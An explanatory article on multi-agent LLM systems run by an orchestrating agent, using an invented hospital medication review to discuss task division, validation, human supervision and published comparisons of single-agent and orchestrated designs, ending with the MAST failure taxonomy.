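# Multi-agent LLM systems run by a central orchestrating agent: dividing, checking and supervising the work in high-stakes use

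## How an orchestrated system works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. An agent is an LLM working in a loop. It chooses an action, known as a tool call, such as a database query, then reads the result and chooses again until it finishes. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one job. In an orchestrated system, one of them, the orchestrator, receives the request, divides it, assigns the parts to specialised agents called workers, and combines their results into a single answer.

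The loop separates an agent from older ways of using a language model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with LLM workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. A program that always sends a letter to one model for a summary and then to another for translation is a workflow and contains no agent, even though it uses two models. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes much the same distinction, noting that several agents, external tools or a multi-step pipeline do not by themselves make a system agentic. The difference matters to anyone who has to approve such a system, because an engineer can read a workflow's steps before it runs. An agent's steps are known only afterwards, from its trace, the full record of its messages, tool calls and results.

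### One patient, from request to answer

In an invented example, a hospital discharges 200 patients a day, and an orchestrated system reviews each patient's medication before they leave. The system has an orchestrator and four workers: one extracts facts from the patient's record, one adjusts doses to kidney function, one looks for drug interactions and one retrieves clinical guidelines. It also has a validator, which is a program, model or person that accepts a result, rejects it or returns it for more work before anyone uses it. A pharmacist makes the final decision.

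One of the 200 patients is an 82-year-old woman going home after pneumonia. She takes nine drugs, including ibuprofen for her knees and apixaban, a blood thinner, at 5 mg twice a day for an irregular heartbeat. Her record has two values for creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood as the kidneys weaken: 98 micromoles per litre from a clinic visit in spring, and 160 from this morning.

The ward doctor asks for a review. The orchestrator is the only agent that exchanges messages with her, so it is also the interface agent. It starts with decomposition, which means dividing the task into parts it can assign separately. The work on doses and interactions depends on the record, so extraction has to come first. The other three workers can then run in parallel.

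The orchestrator sends each worker a brief containing instructions and context. It asks the extraction worker for every current drug with its dose, plus the latest weight and creatinine, each with a date and a place in the record. It gives the dosing worker the patient's age, weight, creatinine and drug list, but not the doctor's request, and asks which doses need to change. As Reid and colleagues point out, workers in this kind of system generally do not see the full task. A worker can therefore answer its brief correctly and still be wrong about the patient. If the extraction worker had returned the spring creatinine, the dosing worker would have confirmed 5 mg, which would have been correct for the numbers it was given.

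With this morning's value it recommends 2.5 mg twice a day, because the patient is over 80 and her creatinine is above 133, which together call for the lower dose. The interactions worker reports that taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises the risk of bleeding. The guideline worker returns passages on both points. The validator receives all of these results, finds that the interactions result covers only eight of the nine drugs, and sends it back. The orchestrator issues a corrected brief, and the second result passes.

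The orchestrator next combines the results into one recommendation, a step called synthesis. This includes finding connections that neither the dosing brief nor the interactions brief covers. Here, ibuprofen can also damage the kidneys, so it may be part of the reason for the raised creatinine. In its draft, the orchestrator proposes to halve the apixaban, stop the ibuprofen, offer paracetamol and repeat the kidney test within a week. It then passes the case to the pharmacist, a step known as escalation. She compares the draft with the record and approves it, and the doctor receives one answer.

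Published systems resemble parts of this design. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrator assigned each retrieval, extraction or dosing task to a dedicated worker, and accuracy held up better than a single agent's as the batches grew. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, the orchestrator reads a written case and chooses among seven specialist agents, one for each warning sign of a headache with a dangerous cause. If the case contains clues to only two of the signs, only those two agents run. A single agent could also attempt the whole job. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* describes one that is told to optimise a patient's anticoagulation and then retrieves guidelines, assesses bleeding risk and checks interactions by itself.

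### The same system in symbols

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents. E is the environment they act on, which in the hospital is the patient record, the drug database and the guideline library. C is the set of communication links between agents, and Ω (omega) is the orchestration policy, the rules for how the work proceeds. If A has only one member, the system is a single agent.

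Each agent has a language model, a set of permitted tool calls, a memory and a decision function π that turns its history into its next action. At step t the agent holds a history hₜ, and one turn of the loop runs as follows:

αₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(αₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ)

The agent chooses an action α, the environment returns an observation o, and the agent appends both to its history. The history begins with the task specification, which for a worker is the brief. When the history exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, the software cuts some of it.

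The policy Ω specifies how the system combines the workers' outputs, whether the orchestrator may override a worker, whether memory carries over from one round of work to the next, and when the work stops. For example, if the dosing worker returns 2.5 mg and the orchestrator's draft has 5 mg, the policy must already specify whether the orchestrator may keep its own figure.

By changing C and Ω, Kim and colleagues obtain four multi-agent arrangements. Their name for the peer-to-peer one is "decentralized".

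| Arrangement | Links (C) | With four workers | How the answer forms (Ω) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker to an aggregator | 4 links | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them |
| Centralised | Orchestrator to each worker | 4 links | The orchestrator directs rounds of work and combines the results |
| Peer-to-peer | Every worker to every other | 6 pairs | The workers debate until they reach consensus |
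| Hybrid | Orchestrator to each worker, plus some peer links | 4 links and up to 6 pairs | The orchestrator combines results after workers have also exchanged messages |

The independent and centralised arrangements have the same number of links and can look identical in a diagram, but they differ in policy. An aggregator that only joins outputs would have passed on the incomplete interactions result, because its rules don't require it to compare outputs or start a second round. Kim and colleagues deliberately left out any correction to measure what parallel work achieves without it, so their independent design is weaker than a team of independent agents whose answers go to a vote.

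They also distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of the work. The centralised arrangement keeps the two clearly separate, since findings travel between the orchestrator and the workers, while direction comes from how the orchestrator divides the work and monitors progress. In a peer-to-peer debate, every message may carry both findings and direction. An investigator who wants to know why the hospital system never checked a certain drug can begin with the orchestrator's plan, whereas in a debate she would have to read the whole exchange.

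The number of model calls in a centrally directed system grows with r × n × k, where r is the number of rounds, n is the number of workers and k is the maximum number of steps each worker takes per round. Four workers taking up to ten steps each per round make up to 80 calls over two rounds, in addition to the orchestrator's own calls.

The symbols leave out the hospital's validator and pharmacist. Kim and colleagues' centralised arrangement has no separate validator because the orchestrator does the checking. A hospital that wants one adds it to A as another agent if it is a language model, or to Ω as a rule if it is an ordinary program, but the pharmacist is in neither A nor Ω.

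### How common the design is in medicine

In the clinical literature, orchestrators are often called supervisor agents. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36% of clinical multi-agent studies use a supervisor that delegates tasks and synthesises the results, 45% use a sequential pipeline in which each agent passes its output to the next, and 9% use a voting scheme. It attributes these figures to *AI Agents in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review that searched the literature up to August 2025 and included 20 peer-reviewed studies.

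The abstract of that review does not break the studies down by design. The percentages cannot be shares of all 20 studies, since 36% of 20 is 7.2. They fit four, five and one out of 11, and no other total up to 20 produces all three figures after rounding. The 36% therefore very probably represents four studies. One study more or fewer would change it by about nine percentage points, so it is a poor basis for calling the supervisor design either standard or rare.

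*Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) examined 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025. It rated multi-agent design as fully implemented in about 82% of them, but found that orchestration layers were mostly only partly implemented.

Agents can also be arranged in a sequential pipeline, which is not among Kim and colleagues' four arrangements. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* describes one for taking patients' histories, in which each agent performs a single narrow step. If the order never changes, much of such a system is a workflow in Reid and colleagues' sense, whatever its developers call it. Peer-to-peer designs also exist. *CPS-Net (Collaborating Physicians in Silico Network)* compares one, built to predict disease, with a supervisor version, though another language model judged the two.

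All these figures count publications rather than systems in use on hospital wards. According to Yi and colleagues, 65% of the 20 studies in Gorenshtein and colleagues' review used synthetic or curated data, and none was a prospective trial across several centres.

### Three activities called supervision

The name "supervisor agent" invites a misunderstanding, because people use "supervision" for three activities that have little in common.

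One job of the orchestrator is to direct its workers. *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents* describes a system that writes artificial Dutch physiotherapy records. The supervisor's prompt casts it as an experienced physiotherapist and tells it to divide the labour, manage handoffs, set priorities, consolidate the contributions and verify that the record is complete. These instructions are sensible, but they are only text given to a language model, which may fail to follow them, just as a worker may fail to follow its brief.

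Limits enforced by software work differently from supervision by the orchestrator. In the hospital, the dosing worker's account can read laboratory results but cannot write prescriptions. If the worker tries to write one, the request fails, no matter what its brief contains or how the model arrived at the idea. An agent under such controls has bounded autonomy, which means it can choose its own steps within limits on tools, data, actions, time and cost. Most importantly, it cannot change those limits. A prompt instruction not to write prescriptions is still the orchestrator's kind of supervision, even if a project plan lists it under access control.

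*Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* argues that the pharmacist's position differs from that of someone checking a chatbot's reply. An agentic system's output may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of model calls that the user never sees, so human supervision means governing a workflow rather than inspecting an answer. The pharmacist can compare the proposed apixaban dose with this morning's creatinine, but she can't know that the interactions worker first left out a drug unless the system shows her the trace.

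A safety case has a gap if it relies on one of these activities in place of another. The access rule that blocks a prescription does not check whether 2.5 mg is the right dose. The orchestrator may notice a missing result, but it does not protect against its own mistakes. The pharmacist can judge the dose, but she has only a few minutes for each patient.

### The two sides of a validation bottleneck

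In the hospital, every worker's result has to pass the validator before the orchestrator may use it. This kind of checkpoint is called a validation layer, and it is a validation bottleneck if all the work must pass through a single one.

Kim and colleagues see the bottleneck as an advantage because it lets a centralised system intercept errors before aggregation, whereas in an independent arrangement a mistake reaches the final output unchecked. They estimate from the traces that errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent systems and 4.4 times in centralised ones. Those figures describe the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the increase over a single agent was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

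Checking every result also requires capacity. Four results for each of 200 patients make 800 a day, not counting repeats. A validator that takes 90 seconds per result and checks them one at a time would need 20 hours, and most patients want to go home before the evening. The hospital can run more copies of a software validator, but it can't add capacity this way if the validator is a pharmacist. When the queue grows, either discharges wait or somebody shortens the check, and others may not be able to tell that it was shortened.

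Relying on a single validator also means that all 200 reviews stop if it fails, and that any kind of error it tends to miss can go undetected for every patient. The worst case is an error that the worker and validator are both prone to, such as using the first creatinine value they find in the record, because the validator then approves a wrong result.

### What makes a use high-stakes

How much this matters depends on the consequences of an error. Reid and colleagues explain that in risk management, a failure mode is a way a system can fail, and assessing the risk means also considering how probable the failure is and how severe its consequences would be. They leave severity for the deploying organisation to assess because it depends heavily on the setting. For example, an outdated creatinine value harms nobody in a training exercise for students.

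A use is high-stakes when an error can do severe or irreversible harm. Two other conditions often make such a use harder to manage. One is that feedback may come late. The woman might go home on the full dose of apixaban and bleed two weeks later in a different town. By then the hospital would have discharged another 2,800 patients through the same system, and the ward staff who could connect the bleed with the review might never hear of it. In the meantime, the staff who use the system cannot tell whether it makes such errors.

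The other condition is legal responsibility. The hospital and the pharmacist who approved the dose may be held responsible for it, and an agent cannot take on that responsibility for them. They will need to show which creatinine value and guideline passage the system used, and what the pharmacist could see when she approved the draft.

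## Deciding whether to divide the task

The hospital could instead give the whole medication review to a single agent with the same record access, drug database and guidelines. That system would be easier to test, and it would avoid errors in the briefs that an orchestrator writes for its workers. Before building an orchestrator and four workers, the hospital needs a reason to expect better results from them, and the evidence for such an improvement varies widely with the kind of task.

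### Large gains on one task, large losses on another

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison. The current version of their paper covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a fixed scoring method). Each model worked alone and in the four multi-agent arrangements, usually with three workers. They report 260 configurations, each of which is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. Averaged over the models, the single agent and the centralised arrangement compare as follows.

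| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Centralised | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
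| PlanCraft | Planning steps in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The traces show why the first and last rows differ so much. On Finance Agent, one worker analysed regulation and news, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same kinds of material one search at a time and covered less of it.

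In PlanCraft, an agent has to make objects from an inventory. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The orchestrator split this task among three workers, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do.

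Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast, because Finance Agent and PlanCraft score almost the same (0.407 and 0.419) on Kim and colleagues' complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The scale would also be a poor guide to a new task, because they set it partly according to how much coordination had hurt performance.

Across all the tasks, the orchestrator made almost no difference to the success rate. The paper reports a mean of 0.463 for the centralised system and 0.466 for the single agent. It labels these as averages over six benchmarks, but they match the average of only four, excluding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Averaging all six rows of the table gives about 0.439 for the centralised system and 0.455 for the single agent. The centralised system took 27.7 turns per task, 285% more than the single agent's 7.2.

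Kim and colleagues say they matched compute, meaning that every arrangement had the same budget of model use, but the details they report are hard to reconcile with this. They give an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for all arrangements (tokens are the pieces of words a model reads and writes), but they also report the 285% overhead. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three workers with three steps each, in up to five rounds, could take 45. If the orchestrated systems really had more compute, their failure to outperform the single agent counts more heavily against them. If the total was fixed, each worker had only a fraction of the single agent's compute, and a hospital willing to pay for more might get better results than the table suggests.

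### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues used these results to fit a regression, an equation that predicts success from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It produced a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because coordination always adds overhead and a better single agent leaves less room for improvement.

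Two coefficients determine the threshold. In the equation, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. The average single-agent score over the six benchmarks is itself about 45.5%. The threshold therefore lies close to the average difficulty of the tasks in this study, and a different set of benchmarks could have moved it. The 0.040 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487).

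The rule depends on the other coefficient, −0.236, and the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. Configurations on the same benchmark resemble each other, so 260 results from six benchmarks provide much less evidence than 260 unrelated results would. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. It rose to 0.084 when they instead corrected for testing 19 coefficients at once. Both values are above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

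They still call this effect, which they name capability saturation, their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score passes both checks. But that coefficient is positive, which means that the other arrangements tend to do well where one agent does well. This is to be expected, and it does not show that extra agents stop helping.

They also report that the threshold matched the results in 15 of 16 combinations (94%) of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores reproduce this figure if a combination counts as a gain whenever the best of the four multi-agent arrangements beats the single agent. Each score comes from only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so the best of four will often beat the single agent by chance.

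In the same scores, the orchestrated system did worse than the single agent in all seven cases where the single agent reached 45% or more. It did better in five of the nine cases where the single agent scored lower. For a hospital, which has to choose its arrangement beforehand, the rule is therefore more useful as a warning against adding agents than as a reason to add them. The results by benchmark are consistent with this. The single agent scored below 45% on three of the six benchmarks, and the orchestrator's effect on those three ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 19.2%.

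In high-stakes work, any single agent good enough to consider is already in the range where the rule predicts little benefit from adding more agents. Nobody would use a medication reviewer that is right less than 45% of the time, and even the 80.8% gain only brought financial analysis to 63.1%. The hospital may have other reasons to divide the work, such as giving each worker access to less data, but it should not count on higher average accuracy.

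The full equation has had mixed success as a predictor. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back from the fitting. But an equation with only capability, tools and number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-back results, and adding 16 terms raised this to only 37.3%. They also tested the full equation on three newer models, using only BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted each time that the hybrid arrangement would do best, but another arrangement always did better. The centralised system improved on the single agent in these tests, from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, 36% to 44% with Gemini 3 Pro and 34% to 48% with Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models can evidently still benefit from an orchestrator, at least on tasks that are hard for them.

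### What the error multipliers measure

Kim and colleagues' multipliers of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones can't be multiples of the share of tasks failed, because if a single agent failed on 10% of tasks, independent agents would have to fail on 172%. They can't be multiples of the total work either, since independent agents took 11.4 turns per task and the single agent took 7.2.

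The paper contains three different measures of error, and they give very different impressions.

| Measure (one agent = 1) | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work from coordination failures, estimated from traces | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Failed tasks, calculated from mean success | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual errors | 1.05 | 0.77 (average for arrangements with checking) |

The second row divides each multi-agent system's failure rate by the single agent's. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The centralised system failed on 53.7%, a ratio of 1.01, which is below the paper's range of 1.1 to 1.3. That ratio combines opposite effects, since orchestration cut failures by 43% on Finance Agent and raised them by 66% on PlanCraft.

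Kim and colleagues claim a 22.7% reduction in factual errors where agents or an orchestrator check the work (the 0.77 in the third row), but the failure rate did not fall, and they do not reconcile the two results. Both could be true if the checks mostly remove errors that would not have changed the outcome, or if orchestrated systems more often fail for other reasons, such as running out of steps.

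In the regression, the trace-based multiplier has no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658). The researchers had only one value per arrangement and applied it to all six benchmarks, so the regression could hardly have separated error propagation from the other differences between arrangements. They think overhead and efficiency better explain the differences in performance. The study did not measure patient errors, so a safety case could not rely on the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 as evidence of fewer such errors.

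Their breakdown by type of error is closer to what the hospital needs. The rate of failure to use a fact established earlier fell from 15.8–25.2% at baseline to 8.3% under central coordination. Numerical drift, in which small calculation errors add up to a result more than 5% wrong, fell only from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. Central coordination also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8%. An orchestrator might therefore help keep a drug from being forgotten, but the hospital would do better to use a calculator for doses.

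### Why separate contexts help with large batches

Klang and colleagues found a much larger advantage for orchestration. They mixed three kinds of task: finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. The single agent received a batch of 5 to 80 tasks and could call every tool, while each worker had one task and one tool. With 5 tasks, accuracy was 90.6% with orchestration and 73.1% with the single agent. With 80 tasks, the figures were 65.3% and 16.6%.

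The likely reason is that a single agent has to read the text for every task, while a worker sees only the text for its own. By the eightieth task, the single agent has to find one patient's creatinine among the text of 79 other tasks. Klang and colleagues suggest that this dilutes the model's attention, and they cite earlier work showing that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long text.

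A small calculation shows how fast the reading grows. Suppose that every task takes one turn and adds m tokens to the history. The single agent rereads its whole history at each turn, so over N tasks it reads

m × (1 + 2 + … + N) = m × N(N + 1)/2

tokens, while N separate workers together read m × N. For 80 tasks the single agent reads about 40 times as much, and with several turns per task the ratio rises towards 80. The measured gap for GPT-4.1-mini was 65-fold, with 3.9 million tokens for the single agent and 60,000 for the orchestrated system. The orchestrated system had taken about three times as long as the single agent on batches of five, and on batches of 80 it took a little over a third of the time.

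This is good evidence for separating unrelated tasks, but weaker evidence for using an orchestrator. A hospital would not normally put 80 patients into one conversation. An ordinary program could start a new single agent for each patient, and the patients' records would never mix. Klang and colleagues did not test that option. The comparison is also harder to interpret because some of the large single-agent batches with the two open models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, returned no valid output.

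Accuracy fell as batches grew even with an orchestrator, although each worker still had only one task. This may be partly because the orchestrator had to handle the full list and merge the replies. Model quality also mattered. With an orchestrator, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell only from 96% to 91.4%, while the smaller models' accuracy fell further. If the hospital uses an orchestrator, it would be wise to start a new one for each patient.

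At 65.3% accuracy, about 278 of the 800 results that the hospital's workers produce each day would be wrong. At GPT-4.1-mini's 91.4%, about 69 would be wrong, and if those errors were scattered at random, about 60 of the 200 patients would have at least one. Some of the errors might be harmless, because the scoring required an exact match and could count a correct dose in an unexpected format as wrong. But neither percentage shows which patients have wrong results, so somebody has to check them all. The gain over 16.6% is impressive as a comparison of designs, but it doesn't show whether the system could run unsupervised.

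### When the whole case fits into one context

Reviewing one patient is usually a much smaller job than completing a batch of 80 tasks. Two studies compared a single model with an orchestrated system on short cases, with conflicting results.

*Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested five openly available models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 90 published cases. Each model looked for seven warning signs, either in one step or through an orchestrator and specialists. The researchers also varied the prompt, using either a plain question or one with definitions and criteria from clinical guidelines. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the true warning signs and raises few false ones.

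| Model | One model, plain question | One model, guidelines | Orchestrated, plain question | Orchestrated, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 |

Dividing the task made four of the five models worse with plain questions, but with guidelines it made all five better than the same model working alone with guidelines. Separate contexts may also help explain this, since each specialist needed only one set of criteria, while a single model had to apply the criteria for seven warning signs at once, and its scores fell when it received them. The advantage shrinks if each design gets its best prompt, and it disappears for Llama-3.1-8b.

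The best system found 79.6% of the true warning signs, slightly fewer than the 80.6% that the same model found alone with a plain question, but it raised fewer false alarms. That is not obviously an improvement for screening, where a missed warning sign may mean a missed brain haemorrhage. The researchers consider an F1 of 0.605 insufficient for clinical use. They also had to add ordinary code to call specialists that the orchestrator had failed to call, so part of the system's reliability came from that code.

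The other study, Sanabria's *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* (2026), tested more capable models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, on 100 artificial situations facing a Mars rover. The system had to decide whether the rover should proceed, pause, take another route or ask for human review. In the orchestrated version, four specialists assessed telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning before an orchestrator decided. With GPT-4o, the single agent chose the expected action in 81.0% of runs, compared with 73.4% for the orchestrated version. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 97.4% and 93.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

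The difference in tokens and time was much clearer. With GPT-5.5, orchestration used 3,160 tokens and took 35.6 seconds per decision, compared with 548 tokens and 6.1 seconds for the single agent. It also produced longer lists of hazards, including an average of 2.5 per decision with no apparent basis in the scenario, compared with 1.4 for the single agent. These counts are rough because Sanabria sorted the hazards by matching keywords. The scenarios were short, needed no tools and gave the single agent all the information at once, which is close to the least favourable case for dividing a task. Results could differ for a medication review that requires searching a long record.

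Other clinical evidence also suggests modest gains for much more computation and time. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which generalist clinical agents improved accuracy by 0.5% to 8.9%, with none of the gains statistically significant. The agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and took two to three times as long. These figures apply to agentic work in general rather than orchestration specifically, so they also count against using a single agent where a simpler program would do.

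### A procedure for the hospital

The hospital should first test a single agent. For a fair test, the agent needs the same model and tools as the planned workers, the relevant guidelines and a new context for every patient. Pharmacists can agree on the correct recommendations for a few hundred past discharges, and the hospital can compare the agent's answers with theirs. Twenty cases would not be enough, as the uncertainty in Kim and colleagues' smaller tests shows. With 300 cases and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points.

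Published results can't replace this step, because they describe older models. Kim and colleagues fitted their rule mostly to models from 2025, and Klang and colleagues included Llama 2, from 2023. The newest model in any of these comparisons is GPT-5.5, in Sanabria's study. A model from late 2026 may score much higher as a single agent and lose less accuracy in long contexts. Either change would weaken the case for dividing the work.

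This is also the time to remove anything that does not need an agent. Lu and colleagues argue that a validated specialist model is usually preferable for a narrow task with a stable set of possible answers. The apixaban rule is even narrower. Once the age, weight and creatinine are known, a few lines of code can apply it the same way every time.

If the single agent's results leave room for improvement, the next step is to test whether the parts of the task are independent. For each pair of parts, the hospital can change the result of one and check whether the correct answer to the other changes. Dosing depends on extraction in this way, but separate agents can still handle them because the information passes only once, in one direction. If dosing and interactions repeatedly required each other's intermediate conclusions, the same agent should handle both.

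To apply this test in practice, the hospital gives the orchestrator correct answers to all the parts, written by pharmacists, and checks the final recommendation. If the ibuprofen warning and the apixaban dose are both right but the recommendation misses that ibuprofen may have damaged the kidneys, better workers will not solve the problem. Unless the orchestrator can find that connection reliably, the hospital has divided the task in the wrong place.

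An estimate of the overhead should cover tokens, time and staff. For 200 patients a day, even six times as many tokens may cost little compared with a pharmacist's salary, and an extra half minute per patient hardly matters if the reviews run in parallel. False warnings could be a far larger burden. If orchestration added them at the rate in Sanabria's GPT-5.5 tests, the pharmacist would see about 217 more every day and, at 30 seconds each, spend 1.8 hours on them.

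Using weaker models for some agents to save money can also reduce performance. In Kim and colleagues' tests on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised systems that mixed stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than systems that used the stronger model throughout. Adding workers also raises costs. Their fitted curve implies that going from four agents to eight roughly triples the number of turns, but this is only a rough guide because the curve is based on averages over quite different arrangements.

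Then the hospital can run both designs on the same cases and choose between them. It should decide beforehand how large an improvement would justify the overhead, and count dangerous errors separately, since two systems with the same accuracy can differ in how many patients they would harm. Suppose the single agent gets 276 of the 300 cases right and the orchestrated system 279, with the same number of dangerous errors. A difference of three cases could easily be due to chance and would not justify the additional agents. The hospital might still divide the work to keep the guideline worker away from patients' names and notes. In that case it should give privacy as the reason in the project plan and test whether the division protects it.

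## Dividing the task and briefing the workers

Suppose the tests favour the orchestrated system and the hospital builds it. One of the day's 200 patients is a 74-year-old man who takes colchicine for gout and is going home with three more days of clarithromycin, an antibiotic. His kidney function has halved since admission. The orchestrator puts this morning's creatinine result in the dosing worker's brief and asks which doses to adjust for the kidneys. The dosing worker recommends less colchicine. The interactions worker receives only the list of drugs. It reports that clarithromycin raises blood levels of colchicine and also recommends a lower colchicine dose.

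Both answers are correct for their briefs. A patient with weak kidneys needs a lower dose of colchicine, and so does a patient with healthy kidneys who is taking clarithromycin. But a patient with weak kidneys should not take the two drugs together, because colchicine can build up to a fatal level. Both workers recommend a lower dose, which looks like confirmation to the orchestrator. Checking either answer against its brief would not reveal the error, which lies in how the orchestrator divided the task.

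### How a division goes wrong

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a subtask for one agent, each arrow carries one node's output to another node's input, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. The man's plan is missing the arrow that should carry his kidney function from record extraction to the interactions worker. The software raises no error, because a list of drugs is a usable input on its own.

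The orchestrator can also leave a constraint out of a brief. If the doctor mentions that a patient cannot swallow tablets and the orchestrator doesn't tell the guideline worker, that worker may recommend a tablet. To avoid this, the orchestrator has to keep track of many conditions at once. Language models are much worse at this than at meeting one condition at a time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan in only 0.6% of cases, although it met individual constraints far more often. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and adding external programs that verify the plan raised the best result to about 65%. On a newer test, *DeepPlanning* (2026), the best model got 35.0% of travel plans entirely right.

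Today's models may do better, but even a planner that handles each of ten independent constraints correctly 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

Roles can overlap or leave a gap. The dosing worker and the guideline worker might both propose a dose of apixaban, from different sources, with no rule for which dose to use. A gap is harder to notice. All four hospital workers deal with drugs on the list, so none of them would flag a statin that ward staff stopped on admission and forgot to restart.

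The orchestrator may also choose the wrong worker. For example, it may send a question about a drug interaction to the guideline worker, which will probably return a passage that looks relevant. Finally, a worker may stop before its task is complete, as in the first patient's review, where it stopped after eight of nine drugs, or it may keep searching after the task is complete until it runs out of steps.

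Better briefs reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) tested a system in which a planner gave each possible outcome of a forecasting question to a specialist model, which estimated that outcome's probability. Exactly one of the outcomes will happen, so the estimates for each question should add up to 100%. The study compared specialists that saw only their own outcome with specialists that also received context written by the planner. The context reduced the inconsistency overall, but it increased the inconsistency in three of the 20 questions and eliminated it in none.

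### The MAST taxonomy

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its intended objective. Annotators read traces without fixed categories, described what had gone wrong and grouped the descriptions into 14 failure modes. Three annotators then labelled traces independently and refined the definitions where they disagreed. They eventually reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

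People quote different numbers of traces for this study because it used different sets for different purposes. The kappa of 0.88 comes from 15 traces. The taxonomy is based on about 150 traces that human experts analysed closely. A language model acting as judge labelled the later dataset of more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Its agreement with human annotators was lower, with a kappa of 0.77, so the 0.88 figure doesn't describe the reliability of those labels.

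The shares also differ between versions of the paper. The table compares a preprint from spring 2025 with the later conference version.

| Failure mode | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | **41.8%** | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Repeating a step | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Losing conversation history | 3.3% | 2.8% |
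| Not knowing when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **36.9%** | **32.3%** |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Not asking for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Drifting from the task | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Withholding information | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | **21.3%** | **23.5%** |
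| Ending too early | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 6.7% | 9.1% |

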